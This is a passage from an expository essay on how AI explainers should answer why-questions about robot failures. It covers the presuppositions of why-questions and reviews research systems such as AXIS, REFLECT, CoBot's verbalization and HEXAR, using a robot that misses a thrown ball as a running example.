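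None of these designs can give all four answers about the missed catch. A BDI log or the lower rungs of the ladder can provide the goal and the plan, and a simulation can identify the late tracker. Finding the dim light also requires searching back through the causal network from the lock-on time to whatever delayed it. Yan and colleagues suggest adding causal reasoning to their framework for failures like this. For the catching robot, someone would have to match the log's terms to the simulator's by hand, specifying that the moment when the log records a new belief about the ball's position is the simulator's lock-on time.

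## What does a why-question assume, and how can the assumptions be checked?

All the designs in the last section explain an event the user has already picked out. If the user is wrong about the event, an explainer can search its log or simulator without error and still mislead. For example, if a user looked away too soon to see the robot catch the ball and asks why it missed, "The tracker locked on late" is a bad reply. The explainer has to check the question before it looks for an answer, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what to check.

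A question's assumptions are called its presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", which presupposes that the meeting took place. Someone who replies that there was no meeting denies the presupposition, which is called giving a *corrective answer*. Most theorists don't count it as a direct answer, but it is often the most useful reply.

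### Exceptions to a rule

Sylvain Bromberger's theory of 1966, the first influential account of why-questions, treats them as requests for the exception to a rule. "Why is it the case that *p*?" presupposes *p*. Behind the question stands a general rule that would have led us to expect the opposite, and the rule is false because it has exceptions. An *abnormic law* is the same rule with all its exceptions written in. It has the form

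∀x (Fx → (Ex ↔ (A₁x ∨ … ∨ Aₙx))),

or in words: among things of kind F, the unexpected result E happens when, and only when, one of the listed exceptions holds.

In Bromberger's example, "No gas expands" is a false rule that becomes a true law once we add "unless its temperature rises while its pressure stays constant" and three other exceptions. If a sample expanded because somebody heated it at constant pressure, that heating is the correct answer to why it expanded. "It is a gas" is not part of the answer, although the deduction requires that premise, because someone who believed the false rule would have used the same premise to predict that the sample would not expand.

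The missed catch fits this pattern well. The false rule is that the robot never misses a ball that is in the air for 0.8 seconds, and the exception is "unless the tracker takes more than 0.2 seconds to lock on". On this theory, the answer is therefore the late lock-on. The answer leaves out the fact that somebody threw a ball because, although the miss required a throw, a catch would have required one too.

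Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the form of the law does not settle which answers are correct, although Bromberger wanted it to. A 50-foot wire stretched from the top of a 40-foot upright pole to the ground would touch the ground 30 feet from the base. This is true of every upright pole of that height and of no other, so Bromberger's theory has to accept it as a correct answer to why the pole is 40 feet high, even though it is not a reason for the height. Similarly, in the robot example, "It missed because a hand starting when its hand started would have arrived after the ball" follows the form but does not explain why the hand started then.

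### Topic, contrast class and relevance

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen looked to the context of the question instead of the form of a law. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, identifies a why-question with three things:

- the *topic*, which is the proposition the user asks about;
- the *contrast class*, a set of propositions that includes the topic and the alternatives the user has in mind;
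- the *relevance relation*, which settles what sort of fact would count as a reason.

A direct answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the rest of the class, because A". Anyone who gives this answer asserts that the topic is true, that the other members of the class are false, and that A is true. Van Fraassen thought that "because" adds only the claim that A is the relevant kind of fact.

Suppose the topic is that the robot's hand closed on empty air. If the user expected it to close on the ball, the answer is that the tracker locked on late. If the user expected the arm to stay still once the ball was out of reach, the answer is that the planner did not compare the time left with the time the arm needs. The relevance relation can also vary while the contrast stays fixed. Van Fraassen's example is a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it is warped may want the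 events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that allowed it (a strong magnetic field, say), or the function the warping serves.

David-Hillel Ruben and Dennis Temple thought the contrast class unnecessary, arguing that "why P rather than Q?" means no more than "why P and not Q?". Mark Risjord's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, uses the example of Art, a vegan with a chocolate allergy. The answer to "Why did Art eat fruit rather than ice cream?" is that he is a vegan, and the answer to "Why did Art eat fruit rather than chocolate?" is that he is allergic. If eating only fruit already rules out both of the other desserts, then "fruit and not ice cream" and "fruit and not chocolate" describe the same situation, so on Ruben and Temple's view the two questions should have the same answer. Their answers are clearly different, so I think Risjord has the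 stronger argument.

Van Fraassen derives three presuppositions from the definition of a direct answer: the topic is true, nothing else in the contrast class is true, and at least one fact of the relevant sort is true. The second is easy to overlook. If both robots missed, the question "Why did this robot miss, rather than that one?" needs the correction "they both missed".

He separates whether these presuppositions are true from whether the question *arises*. It arises if the background the speakers accept implies the first two presuppositions and does not rule out the third. People can therefore be right to reject a question in one conversation even if others properly ask it in another. Suppose the robot's log records a successful catch because the catching plan ran to its end, but the user saw the ball hit the floor. The two sides do not yet agree that the robot missed, so they have to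 settle what happened before they can usefully ask why.

A question can also arise and have no answer. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis and only one of them, John, develops paresis, a late complication that strikes only some patients. If it strikes them at random, nothing explains why John got it and the other nine did not. But we can explain why John got it and two people who never had syphilis did not. Similarly, if the tracker's lock-on time varies at random in dim light, there may be no answer when a user asks why the robot missed this ball and caught the last one in the same light. In that case, an explainer that always produces some difference between the two throws will be inventing a cause.

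The weak point of van Fraassen's theory is that it places almost no limits on the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this lets nearly anything answer nearly any why-question. Later writers added limits. Elliott Sober requires the fact and its alternative to trace back to a common cause that favours one over the other, which rules out "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?". Peter Lipton requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the otherwise similar history of the alternative. Lipton's condition is more useful for building an explainer, because a program can apply it. To explain why the robot missed a throw, the program can find a throw that the robot caught, compare the two traces and report where they diverge.

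### What "fail" adds

"The robot missed the ball" describes an outcome. "The robot failed to catch the ball" also implies either that the robot was trying to catch it or that somebody expected it to. Nobody would say that a wall failed to catch a ball that bounced off it. But a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed to go off. Smoke alarms don't try to do anything, so in that case "failed" implies only that somebody expected the alarm to sound.

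The same fact can correct the question on the first reading and answer it on the second. Suppose the robot never received the command. If the user means that the robot tried to catch the ball and missed, the missing command implies that it wasn't trying, which contradicts an assumption of the question. If the user means that a ball-catching robot ought to have caught the ball, the missing command answers the question and may be the whole explanation. The explainer can use much the same words either way, so it doesn't need to find out which the user meant.

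### Four checks, in order

Someone who asks why the robot failed to catch the ball normally assumes four things. Any of them can be false, and the right reply depends on which one is.

| Check | A variant in which it fails | Corrective answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot missed | In good light the tracker locks on at 0.15 seconds and the hand arrives at 0.75. The user looks away before the catch. | "It did catch the ball. Look in its hand." |
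| It had the goal | The command never reached the robot, which was waving to a visitor as the ball went by. | "It wasn't trying to catch the ball. It was waving." |
| It perceived the ball | Somebody left the lens cap on, so the tracker never locks on and the arm never moves. | "It never saw the ball." |
| A catch was possible | The ball is in the air for only 0.5 seconds. | "No catch was possible. The arm needs 0.6 seconds and the ball took 0.5." |

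Strictly speaking, the question presupposes only that the robot missed and, if "fail" implies an attempt, that it was trying to catch the ball. A robot can also fail to catch a ball that it never saw or that was too fast, and either fact would directly answer the question. The assumptions that the robot saw the ball and that the ball was catchable still belong on the list, because a user who asks this question has probably pictured a robot that saw a catchable ball and mishandled it. A reply about the plan or the tracker would leave that picture in place. With the 0.5-second throw, "the tracker locked on at 0.35 seconds" is true but misleading, because the arm would have had to start moving 0.1 seconds before the throw.

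The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The explainer can tell whether the robot missed the ball by looking at its hand, what its goal was by looking in its memory (if it stores goals there), and what it perceived by reading the trace. Checking whether the catch was possible may take only arithmetic, or it may require a simulator. If an early check fails, the later ones are usually unnecessary. For example, if the robot was waving rather than trying to catch the ball, the explainer doesn't need to work out whether it could have caught it.

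The one exception is that when the perception check fails, the explainer should still work out whether a catch was possible and, if it wasn't, mention that first. Suppose the lens cap was on and the flight lasted 0.5 seconds. An explainer that stops at the third check will reply that the robot never saw the ball. If the user then takes off the cap and throws just as hard, the robot will miss again.

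We also need to say what we hold fixed when we call a catch "possible". In the original case, the robot could not have caught the ball either, given the light and the tracker as they were. If we hold everything fixed, every failure of a deterministic machine was unavoidable. The fourth check is worth making only if we hold the throw and the arm fixed and let the rest vary.

### Programs that correct the user

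Database researchers faced this problem long before robotics researchers did. Around 1980 the computer scientist Jerrold Kaplan built CO-OP, a program that answered English questions about the contents of a database. If a user asks which students failed a certain course in a certain term, an ordinary query program returns an empty list even if nobody taught the course that term, and the user concludes that everybody passed. When CO-OP got an empty result, it tested the parts of the query separately, and if the course had no match in that term, it reported that instead. The method takes little computation because the program checks the assumptions only when the result is empty, but for the same reason it misses false assumptions behind questions that return something.

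A why-question about an agent needs a comparison with what the agent could have done. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built this comparison into a simulated shopping robot. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has two rules, written in a temporal logic (a logic with operators for "always" and "eventually"). It must never leave the shop holding something it has not bought, and it must leave holding as many things as possible. The rule against theft takes priority, so no quantity of goods can justify breaking it. The robot computes the actions that violate the rules least, and it buys the glasses.

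When a user asks why something was so, the program replies in one of three ways:

- The premise is false. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses, which corrects the user and supplies the counterexample at once.
- Nothing else was possible. If the user asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that it could not have.
- An alternative existed. The program constructs one and compares it with what the robot did. If the user asks why it didn't leave with both items, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. On request it describes the theft in detail. If the user asks why it bought the glasses, it admits that it could have avoided doing so without breaking a more important rule, by buying the watch instead.

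These replies cover the first and last of the four checks. The program doesn't need the other two, because its designers supply the rules and assume that the robot knows how its world works. A more serious limit is that they also assume the robot has acted optimally. The program therefore never checks whether the alternative might have been better, which is what a user suspects when something has gone wrong.

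Suppose Kasenberg and colleagues' program had to explain the missed catch. If the programmer treats the tracker's delay as part of the world, no sequence of actions available to the robot leads to a catch, so the program will reply that a catch was impossible. The user may conclude that the throw was too fast or the arm too slow, even though a brighter lamp would have made the catch possible. A designer who copies this scheme should make the program also identify the obstacle.

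### Questioning a simulator

In a busier setting nobody can list all the alternatives in advance. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model selects the alternatives to try. The model has four commands for a driving simulator: add a vehicle, remove one, simulate what would have happened if a vehicle had acted differently, and look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment. After each simulation the model drafts an explanation. The process ends after ten rounds, or sooner if the model signals that it has enough information.

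In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, the second car moves to the left lane, and a user asks why. AXIS reruns the scene without the first car, and the second car stays in its lane. It then puts the first car back and forces the second car to stay in its lane, which makes the drive slower and less safe. It also checks a third car and finds it had no influence. Without a simulator, the same model had produced the explanation that the first car's lane change created space, which is nearly the opposite of the real cause.

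Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, with up to three questions about each. (Their description of the method lists OpenAI's o1 among the five, but the results are for o4-mini.) Another model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and scored it from 1 to 5, then tried to predict the car's goal and next action from the explanation.

| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → with AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → with AXIS |
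|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions, so several of the models' unaided explanations were no help or worse. The simulator improved correctness for every model, but I would not rely on the size of the gain, because the standard errors are around 0.3 points and the scores were selected differently. AXIS drafts an explanation in each round, and its scores are for the round the judge rated highest, whereas the unaided model's scores were not selected this way. No people took part, and the judge tended to mark explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár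 and colleagues suspect most people would prefer not to have.

Two of the scenarios contain a vehicle that drives irrationally, which the models mostly ignored. They seem to have assumed that everybody obeys the rules of the road, so they never simulated a driver breaking them. Three scenarios contain hidden vehicles. The prompt included a warning that there might be some, but the models either overlooked them or treated every other vehicle as hidden. A simulator can test an assumption only if the explainer thinks to test it, and here the false assumption was the explainer's own. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

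AXIS also has no separate step for rejecting the question. To use it for the ball-catching robot, an engineer would have to run the four checks first, and add a command for changing the light, because the four existing commands act only on vehicles.

### Finding a goal in behaviour

Checking the goal is easy for a BDI agent and hard for an agent whose program nobody outside the company can read. One way for outsiders to check it is to use the intention-aware policy graphs mentioned in the last section. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one.

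An observer first chooses a few simple descriptions of a situation, such as "holding an onion" or "the pot is empty", and sorts everything the agent did into the resulting states. The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action *a* in each state *s*, which gives the probability P(a | s), and how often that action leads to each next state *s′*, which gives P(s′ | s, a). The observer also proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in any of them. For the desire to serve soup, for example, S_d contains the states in which the agent is standing at the serving hatch with soup in hand, and a_d is "interact".

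The agent's *intention* towards the desire *d* in state *s* is the probability that it will go on to fulfil it:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path),

where the sum runs over all the paths from *s* to a state in S_d. A sceptical user can set a *commitment threshold* and disregard any intention below it. A high threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour without an explanation.

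The graph can then be used to answer three kinds of question. The answer to "What does the agent intend to do?" is whatever desires are above the threshold. The answer to "How?" is the path along which the intention rises fastest. The answer to "Why this action?" is that the action is expected to raise the intention, or at least has some chance of raising it, as with buying a lottery ticket. If the action does neither for any desire on the list, the method classes it as unintentional. In one state of the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents make onion soup, one agent had an intention of 0.82 to serve soup, and its next action had a 0.99 probability of raising that value slightly.

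In the same game, a graph can overturn an assumption about a goal. One trained agent never served the soup when it was in a position to, though it quite often added an onion to the pot when it had the chance. The question "Why did it fail to serve the soup?" assumes that the agent was trying to serve it. That assumption needs correcting, because at the hatch the agent only had to choose to serve, and it never did. Another agent in the same kitchen never got into a position to fulfil any of the three desires on the observers' list. This doesn't show what that agent was after, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call its behaviour unexplainable in terms of those desires.

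Policy graphs cannot properly answer "why *not*?" questions. An observer can compare the action the agent took with the one the user expected, but if the agent hardly ever took the expected action, there is almost no data on where it leads. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, also warns that not every agent has explicit intentions. An observer who attributes an intention to an agent has made a useful prediction about its behaviour, but has not found that intention inside the machine.

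### Not trying and not being able

A low intention can mean that the agent rarely tries or that it rarely succeeds. Montese points out that the formula mixes the two because it multiplies the probability of the agent's choice, P(a | s), by the probability of the world's response, P(s′ | s, a). She therefore proposes the *potential intention*, the highest value the intention could take if the agent chose every action to fulfil the desire.

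In the simplest possible graph, a ball is in the air and the robot either reaches for it or does not. The robot can catch the ball only if it reaches, so the intention to catch it is the probability of reaching times the probability that a reach succeeds. The potential intention is what the intention would be if the robot always reached.

| Robot | Reaches | Catches when it reaches | Intention | Potential intention |
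|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Mostly idle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Idle four times in five | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The slow robot achieves 0.18 out of the 0.2 its arm allows, while the mostly idle robot achieves a tenth of what it could. The robot in the last row has the same intention as the slow one, but a user who asked why each fails so often would need different answers. The slow robot needs a faster arm, whereas the failures of the robot in the last row call for an explanation of why it so seldom reaches. Under a commitment threshold of 0.5, none of the three would count as intending to catch the ball, and these differences would be hidden.

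For the four checks, a potential intention of zero suggests that no catch was possible, and a high potential with a low intention suggests that the robot did not have the goal, though neither inference is safe. If a capable robot has a lens cap on, an observer who can see the ball will record that the robot could catch it and doesn't reach, which looks the same as indifference. The measure can distinguish a robot that doesn't choose to catch the ball from one that can't, but it can't show whether the robot doesn't want the ball or doesn't know it is there, so perception has to be checked separately.

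The numbers can also be misleading when a task has many steps. If an agent picks the right action nine times in ten and any slip ends the attempt, then over ten steps it gets only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its potential, even though it was trying throughout. An idle agent's potential is also estimated from little data. In 100 throws, the mostly idle robot reaches only ten times, so its score of 0.9 comes from nine catches in ten tries. Montese has defined the measure but has not yet reported any experiments with it.

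### Agents that are bad at reaching their goals

All these methods infer an agent's goal from what it tends to bring about, so they work badly for an agent that tends to fail. Suppose the robot misses nineteen balls out of twenty. If we assume agents usually get what they want, "it wants its hand to arrive after the ball" predicts its record far better than "it wants to catch the ball". A program that scores goals by how well they predict outcomes will score the first higher, though hardly anyone would accept it.

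The obvious fix is to credit the robot with both a goal and limits, then ask what an agent with those limits would do to pursue that goal. A robot whose goal is to get the ball, but which has this arm and this tracker, will arrive too late in dim light and miss. This prediction is as good as the perverse one. Similarly, Dennett observed that when people's predictions about somebody fail, they first revise what they think the person knew.

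The problem with this repair is that any goal will fit any behaviour if the explainer adds enough limits. One could say that the robot wants to play the violin but has no violin, no training and a mistaken belief about where violins are. An explainer should therefore count only limits that it can establish without reference to the goal. The arm's speed qualifies because an engineer can time it with no ball in the room, and the tracker's delay in dim light also qualifies.

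Changing a limit also distinguishes between rival goals. If someone turns up the light until the tracker locks on at 0.15 seconds, a robot whose goal is to catch the ball will start at once, arrive at 0.75 seconds and catch it. A robot whose goal is to arrive late will have to wait. The test only works if the agent would succeed under some condition, and a sufficiently poor planner may miss whatever the light or the speed of its arm. An explainer can still look up the goal if the robot's program stores it explicitly, but if the robot runs on a learnt policy, the explainer may have to tell the user that it doesn't know whether the robot was trying to catch the ball.

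## How can an explainer tell which level a question calls for?

Suppose a user asks why the robot missed the ball, and everything the question assumes is true. The explainer still has four true answers to choose from. Three kinds of evidence can help it choose: the wording of the question, what the user already knows, and what went wrong in the robot.

### The wording of the question

The wording of some questions shows which level they call for. Only someone who knows that the robot has a tracker would ask "Why did you lock on so late?", and an answer about the goal would not help them. Someone who asks "Why did you wave at me?" is thinking about intentions. The wording of "Why did you do that?" doesn't indicate a level.

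CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, can adjust its vocabulary to suit its listener. It carries things and escorts visitors around several connected buildings, and the people who meet it want to know different things about its journeys. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, describe how it recounts a route according to three settings:

- *Abstraction* is the vocabulary. Level 1 uses map coordinates, level 2 uses distances, angles and times, level 3 uses left and right turns, and level 4 uses landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
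- *Specificity* is the amount of detail, from a general picture of the whole trip, through a summary of each floor, to a narrative that covers every stretch of the route.
- *Locality* is the part of the trip that the listener cares about, which can be all of it, one region, or the surroundings of one place.

Depending on its settings, CoBot can name every corridor, lift and kitchen on its way from office 3201 to office 7416, or report only that it travelled 56.18 metres in 75 seconds on the seventh floor.

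Abstraction and specificity are separate settings, so a listener can change the level without changing the amount of detail. Rosenthal and colleagues generated descriptions of 24 routes at all 36 combinations of settings. The detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, and the general pictures between 10 and 18. Among the shorter descriptions, those at the landmark level were longest because naming a corridor takes more words than giving a distance, so a listener who asked for a higher level to get a shorter answer would have got a longer one.

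Veloso's group later trained a program to infer the settings from a user's request. They asked 100 people online to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office and to write how they would ask it about its path. The 2,400 requests they collected each had one of six labels (high or low on each of the three settings). The best classifier, which looked at the words in a request, chose the right label 73% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. It can learn, for example, that "exactly" calls for a detailed narrative and that "in terms of what you computed" calls for coordinates.

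The classifier did worse when seven people used it to revise CoBot's descriptions. It identified the intended change in 46 of 84 exchanges, or 55%. The users judged the new description to match what they wanted in 40 exchanges and to almost match in another 12. The online survey may have made the task look too easy, because its instructions included words such as "thoroughly" and "briefly", which people could repeat. Users also mix up the settings. One was supposed to ask for a shorter description but asked to hear about the whole path instead. The program classified this as a request to cover more of the route, and the user was satisfied with the result.

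A more basic limit is that all of these settings produce descriptions rather than explanations. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) gives the example of a robot that describes its trip by saying it arrived by Fifth Avenue, and explains it by adding that this was the shortest path. The researchers' intended users included an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. CoBot could tell this person how long each corridor took, but not what held it up. Its abstraction setting only makes the description of the same events coarser or finer, which is one of the four things that "higher" can mean. With the same settings, the catching robot could report the position of its hand at each instant, or that it reached for the ball and missed, but not that the tracker was late.

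Later systems can draw on more than the route. Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended verbalization to a humanoid kitchen robot in *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*. Researchers then trained neural networks to answer questions about a robot's past, but according to *Learning to Forget* (2026), these networks did poorly on unfamiliar experiences and on questions unlike those in their training data. More recent systems use general-purpose language models. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) describes a tree-shaped memory, with raw data such as joint positions at the bottom and the robot's goals further up. A language model can search such a tree to answer a question about a goal. The search then determines the level, and a developer can't score that choice as easily as CoBot's six labels.

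### What the user's expected plan reveals

The wording of a question shows what the user is asking about. To tell the user something new, the explainer also needs to know what they don't know. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) use the plan the user expected to infer this missing knowledge.

In one example, a rover on Mars has to sample a rock. It drives to its lander, recharges, then drives to the rock and takes the sample. A human observer expected it to drive straight to the rock. The rover knows that it can take a sample only if its battery is above 75%, but it doesn't know how much the observer knows about its battery or storage.

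The rover plans with a model, M = ⟨P, S, A, I, G⟩. P is a set of facts that can be true or false, S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. Each state is the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan works if each action's conditions hold when the rover takes it and the goal is true at the end.

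Sreedharan and colleagues represent someone who knows less by deleting a fact throughout the model. If they delete "the battery is above 75%", taking a sample no longer requires a charged battery. They also mark the effects of such an action as uncertain, because the reduced model lacks the information to determine whether it succeeds. Every plan that works in the full model still works in the reduced one, but so do some plans that would fail in reality, such as driving straight to the rock.

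Deleting facts one at a time produces a *lattice* of models. The rover's full model is at the bottom, and each step up removes one more fact. The rover's lattice involves four facts: that the battery is above 25%, above 50% and above 75%, and that the sample store is full. If any combination of *n* facts can be missing, the lattice contains 2ⁿ models, so four facts give 16. The lattice is a partial order like those in the first section. A model that lacks only the 75% fact and a model that lacks only the storage fact are both above the full model, but neither is above the other.

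The method assumes that the user's picture of the task, M_H, is one of the models in the lattice. The user's expected plan narrows down which one. If an observer expects the rover to drive straight to the rock, that plan must work in the observer's model, so the explainer can discard every model in which it fails. In the lattice that Sreedharan and colleagues draw for this example, six models remain. All six lack the 75% fact, because that fact rules out the direct route. They differ in which of the other facts they include, and the observer may or may not know those facts.

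An *explanation* is a set of facts E that makes every plan the user expected fail once we add it to the user's picture. If F is the set of expected plans, then

for every plan π in F, π does not reach the goal in M_H + E.

The explainer can answer without knowing which of the six models is the observer's. Facts that rule out a plan for someone who knows very little also rule it out for someone who knows more, because extra facts only add requirements. The explainer can therefore look for an explanation that works for the least informed of the possible users, and it will work for the rest. In the rover's case, the explainer only needs to say that taking a sample requires a battery above 75%. The observer may also be unaware of the 25% threshold and the limited storage, but those facts wouldn't help answer the question.

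### Finding the smallest explanation

Someone who expected several different plans may need several facts, because one fact may not rule out all of those plans. The explainer should choose the smallest set of facts that together rule out every expected plan. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem.

Sreedharan and colleagues use the similarity to prove that their problem is *NP-complete*. Checking that *k* given facts rule out every expected plan is quick. Finding *k* such facts is at least as hard as set cover, because any set cover problem can be rewritten as an explanation problem, with one expected plan for each town and one fact for each site. A program that could always find the smallest explanation quickly could therefore solve every set cover problem quickly, and nobody knows a method that does that.

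In practice, the difficulty arises only when the user expected several plans. If the user expected just one, the explainer can try facts one by one until it finds one that rules the plan out. In Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments, a single fact was enough for every problem with one expected plan. People often have only one alternative in mind, as the rover's observer did, so the explainer will often have this easier problem to solve.

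To rule out several plans, Sreedharan and colleagues propose a *greedy* search. At each step, it counts the changes each fact would require in the user's picture of the actions, and adds the fact with the fewest changes per remaining plan ruled out. The 75% rule, for example, applies to sampling soil as well as rock, so it requires more changes than a rule about one action. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the resulting explanation requires at most ln *k* times the minimum number of changes, where *k* is the largest number of plans that any one fact rules out. That can't be right when *k* is 1, since ln 1 is 0 and the explanation would require no changes. The usual guarantee for this kind of search is a factor of 1 + ln *k*.

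Tests of the search used 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. In the rover domain with four expected plans, finding the explanation with the fewest changes took an average of 204 seconds, and the greedy search took 49. The greedy explanations needed about 5% more changes. Both kinds needed around 11 changes, compared with 193 for telling the user everything. The reduction was much smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where the shortest explanation still needed 136 of a possible 221 changes. The experiments measured the number of changes and computing time, and no users took part.

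### When the user is mistaken

The method assumes that the user's understanding is incomplete but contains nothing false. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the rover can recharge only from solar panels. The 75% rule explains why the direct route fails, but the observer still won't understand why the rover went to the lander. Adding missing facts isn't enough, because the observer also has to give up the false belief.

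Sreedharan and colleagues left false beliefs to future work. Some of them had earlier developed *model reconciliation*, which changes the user's picture until the robot's plan looks like the best one. This could in principle correct a false belief, but the method covers only users whose picture is as detailed as the robot's, and it requires that picture as an input.

Later papers relax other assumptions. The lattice requires the user and the robot to describe the task in the same terms. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, instead build explanations from concepts the user specifies, for systems whose own representation of the task is unreadable. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, propose simplifying the model for users who can't reason as powerfully as the system, because giving them more facts may make things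 worse.

The 2018 method has a different problem with the missed catch. It treats the robot's own model as correct, but the robot started its swing as if it could still reach the ball. The plan the user expected (find the ball, move the hand, catch it) therefore presumably works in the robot's model too, so no fact in that model can rule it out. An engineer would have to give the explainer a better model that includes the timings.

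Even with a better model, the greedy search would have trouble because it assumes that a set of facts rules out a plan only if at least one of those facts does so by itself. That assumption is reasonable for conditions that either hold or don't, but durations add up. A user who hears only that the tracker took 0.35 seconds can suppose that the arm is fast enough to make up for it, and one who hears only that the arm takes 0.6 seconds can suppose that the tracker locked on immediately. The user needs both facts to see why the robot missed.

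### Looking for the failure first

An explainer that knows little about the user can start from the fault. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) presents a system that does this, explaining a robot's failures using what its cameras, microphone and other sensors recorded. The system first summarises the recording at three levels. The lowest level lists the objects in view at each moment, their states and positions, and any sounds. The middle level describes the important moments in sentences. The highest level contains only what the robot observed at the end of each subgoal.

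REFLECT then uses a language model (GPT-4 in the tests) to check, in order, whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If it finds a failed subgoal, it gives the model the middle-level summary up to that point and prompts it for the cause. If the robot achieved every subgoal but the task still failed, the plan was probably wrong, so REFLECT gives the model the plan and the final state of the room and prompts it to find the plan's error.

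A robot's two attempts to boil water show the difference. In one, the robot tries to put a pot on the stove at 44 seconds, but its gripper is empty. The middle-level summary includes the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so the explanation is that the robot dropped the pot on the way. In the other, every step succeeds, but the plan is wrong because it has the robot put the pot on the fourth burner and turn on the second.

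Liu and colleagues compared this procedure with giving the model the same summary and asking directly for an explanation. Human evaluators judged what share of the explanations were correct and informative:

| Type of failure | Asking directly | REFLECT |
|---|---|---|
| Execution, simulated | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Planning, simulated | 61.4% | 84.2% |
| Execution, real robot | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| Planning, real robot | 71.4% | 78.6% |

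The simulated results are strong evidence that it helps to locate the failure before explaining it, although in the simulator REFLECT had perfect information about which objects were present and what state they were in. The real-robot results cover only 30 failures. The percentages fit a split of 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so the difference in the last row is a single case.

The lower levels of the summary also matter, because the model's score for simulated execution failures fell to 76.7% when it was given only the subgoal level. From that level, the model could identify that the pot was no longer in the gripper, but not that the robot had dropped it. When a robot failed to cook an egg, the model's direct answer was that the robot had no egg in its gripper, whereas REFLECT identified the closed fridge as the cause. Yan and colleagues could not have found this kind of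 cause in their logs.

REFLECT would have the opposite difficulty with the missed catch. It could detect that the hand didn't reach the meeting point in time, but not the late lock-on, which happened inside the robot's software, where no camera or microphone could record it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is less effective for failures of low-level control. It also doesn't take a user's question as input, so it always explains the failure, whatever the user wanted to know.

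### A selector with several explainers

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) combines the search for a failure with the wording of the question. It describes a robot that helps people at home. The robot can move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas, and a planner arranges these skills into tasks. The four skills and the planner each have their own *component explainer*, and the five explainers work in different ways. The navigation explainer is a language model that reads the navigation logs. The explainer for asking for help uses a causal model to work out what would have led to success. The speech explainer fills in a template when an utterance takes too long.

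When a user asks a question, a *selector* chooses one of the five explainers. It first checks the most recent plan. If a skill failed, it chooses that skill's explainer, and if the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's. If it finds neither problem, it passes the question to a language model, which chooses the explainer that best fits the question's wording.

Love and colleagues created 20 situations that might need explaining, such as a robot that can't drive because it is still plugged into its charger. They ran each with three versions of the user's instruction and asked three questions about each run, ranging from "What happened?" to questions about a specific problem, for a total of 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and had a language model merge the answers.

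| | HEXAR | One model, all logs | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Root cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The last column matters most for choosing a level. The merged version always included the right explainer and usually identified the root cause, but nearly a third of its answers also contained something false. In the charger case, it correctly explained that charging had disabled navigation, but falsely added that the plan had left out a trip to the kitchen. Answering at every level is therefore not a safe option for an explainer that is unsure which level to use.

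Much of this difference arose because the planner's explainer tended to invent faults in plans that had none, and the merged answers repeated them. Every language model in the test was Phi-4, which is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and a stronger model might invent fewer faults. The three people who scored the answers co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which system had produced each answer, and they rarely disagreed.

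### When the failed part is the wrong answer

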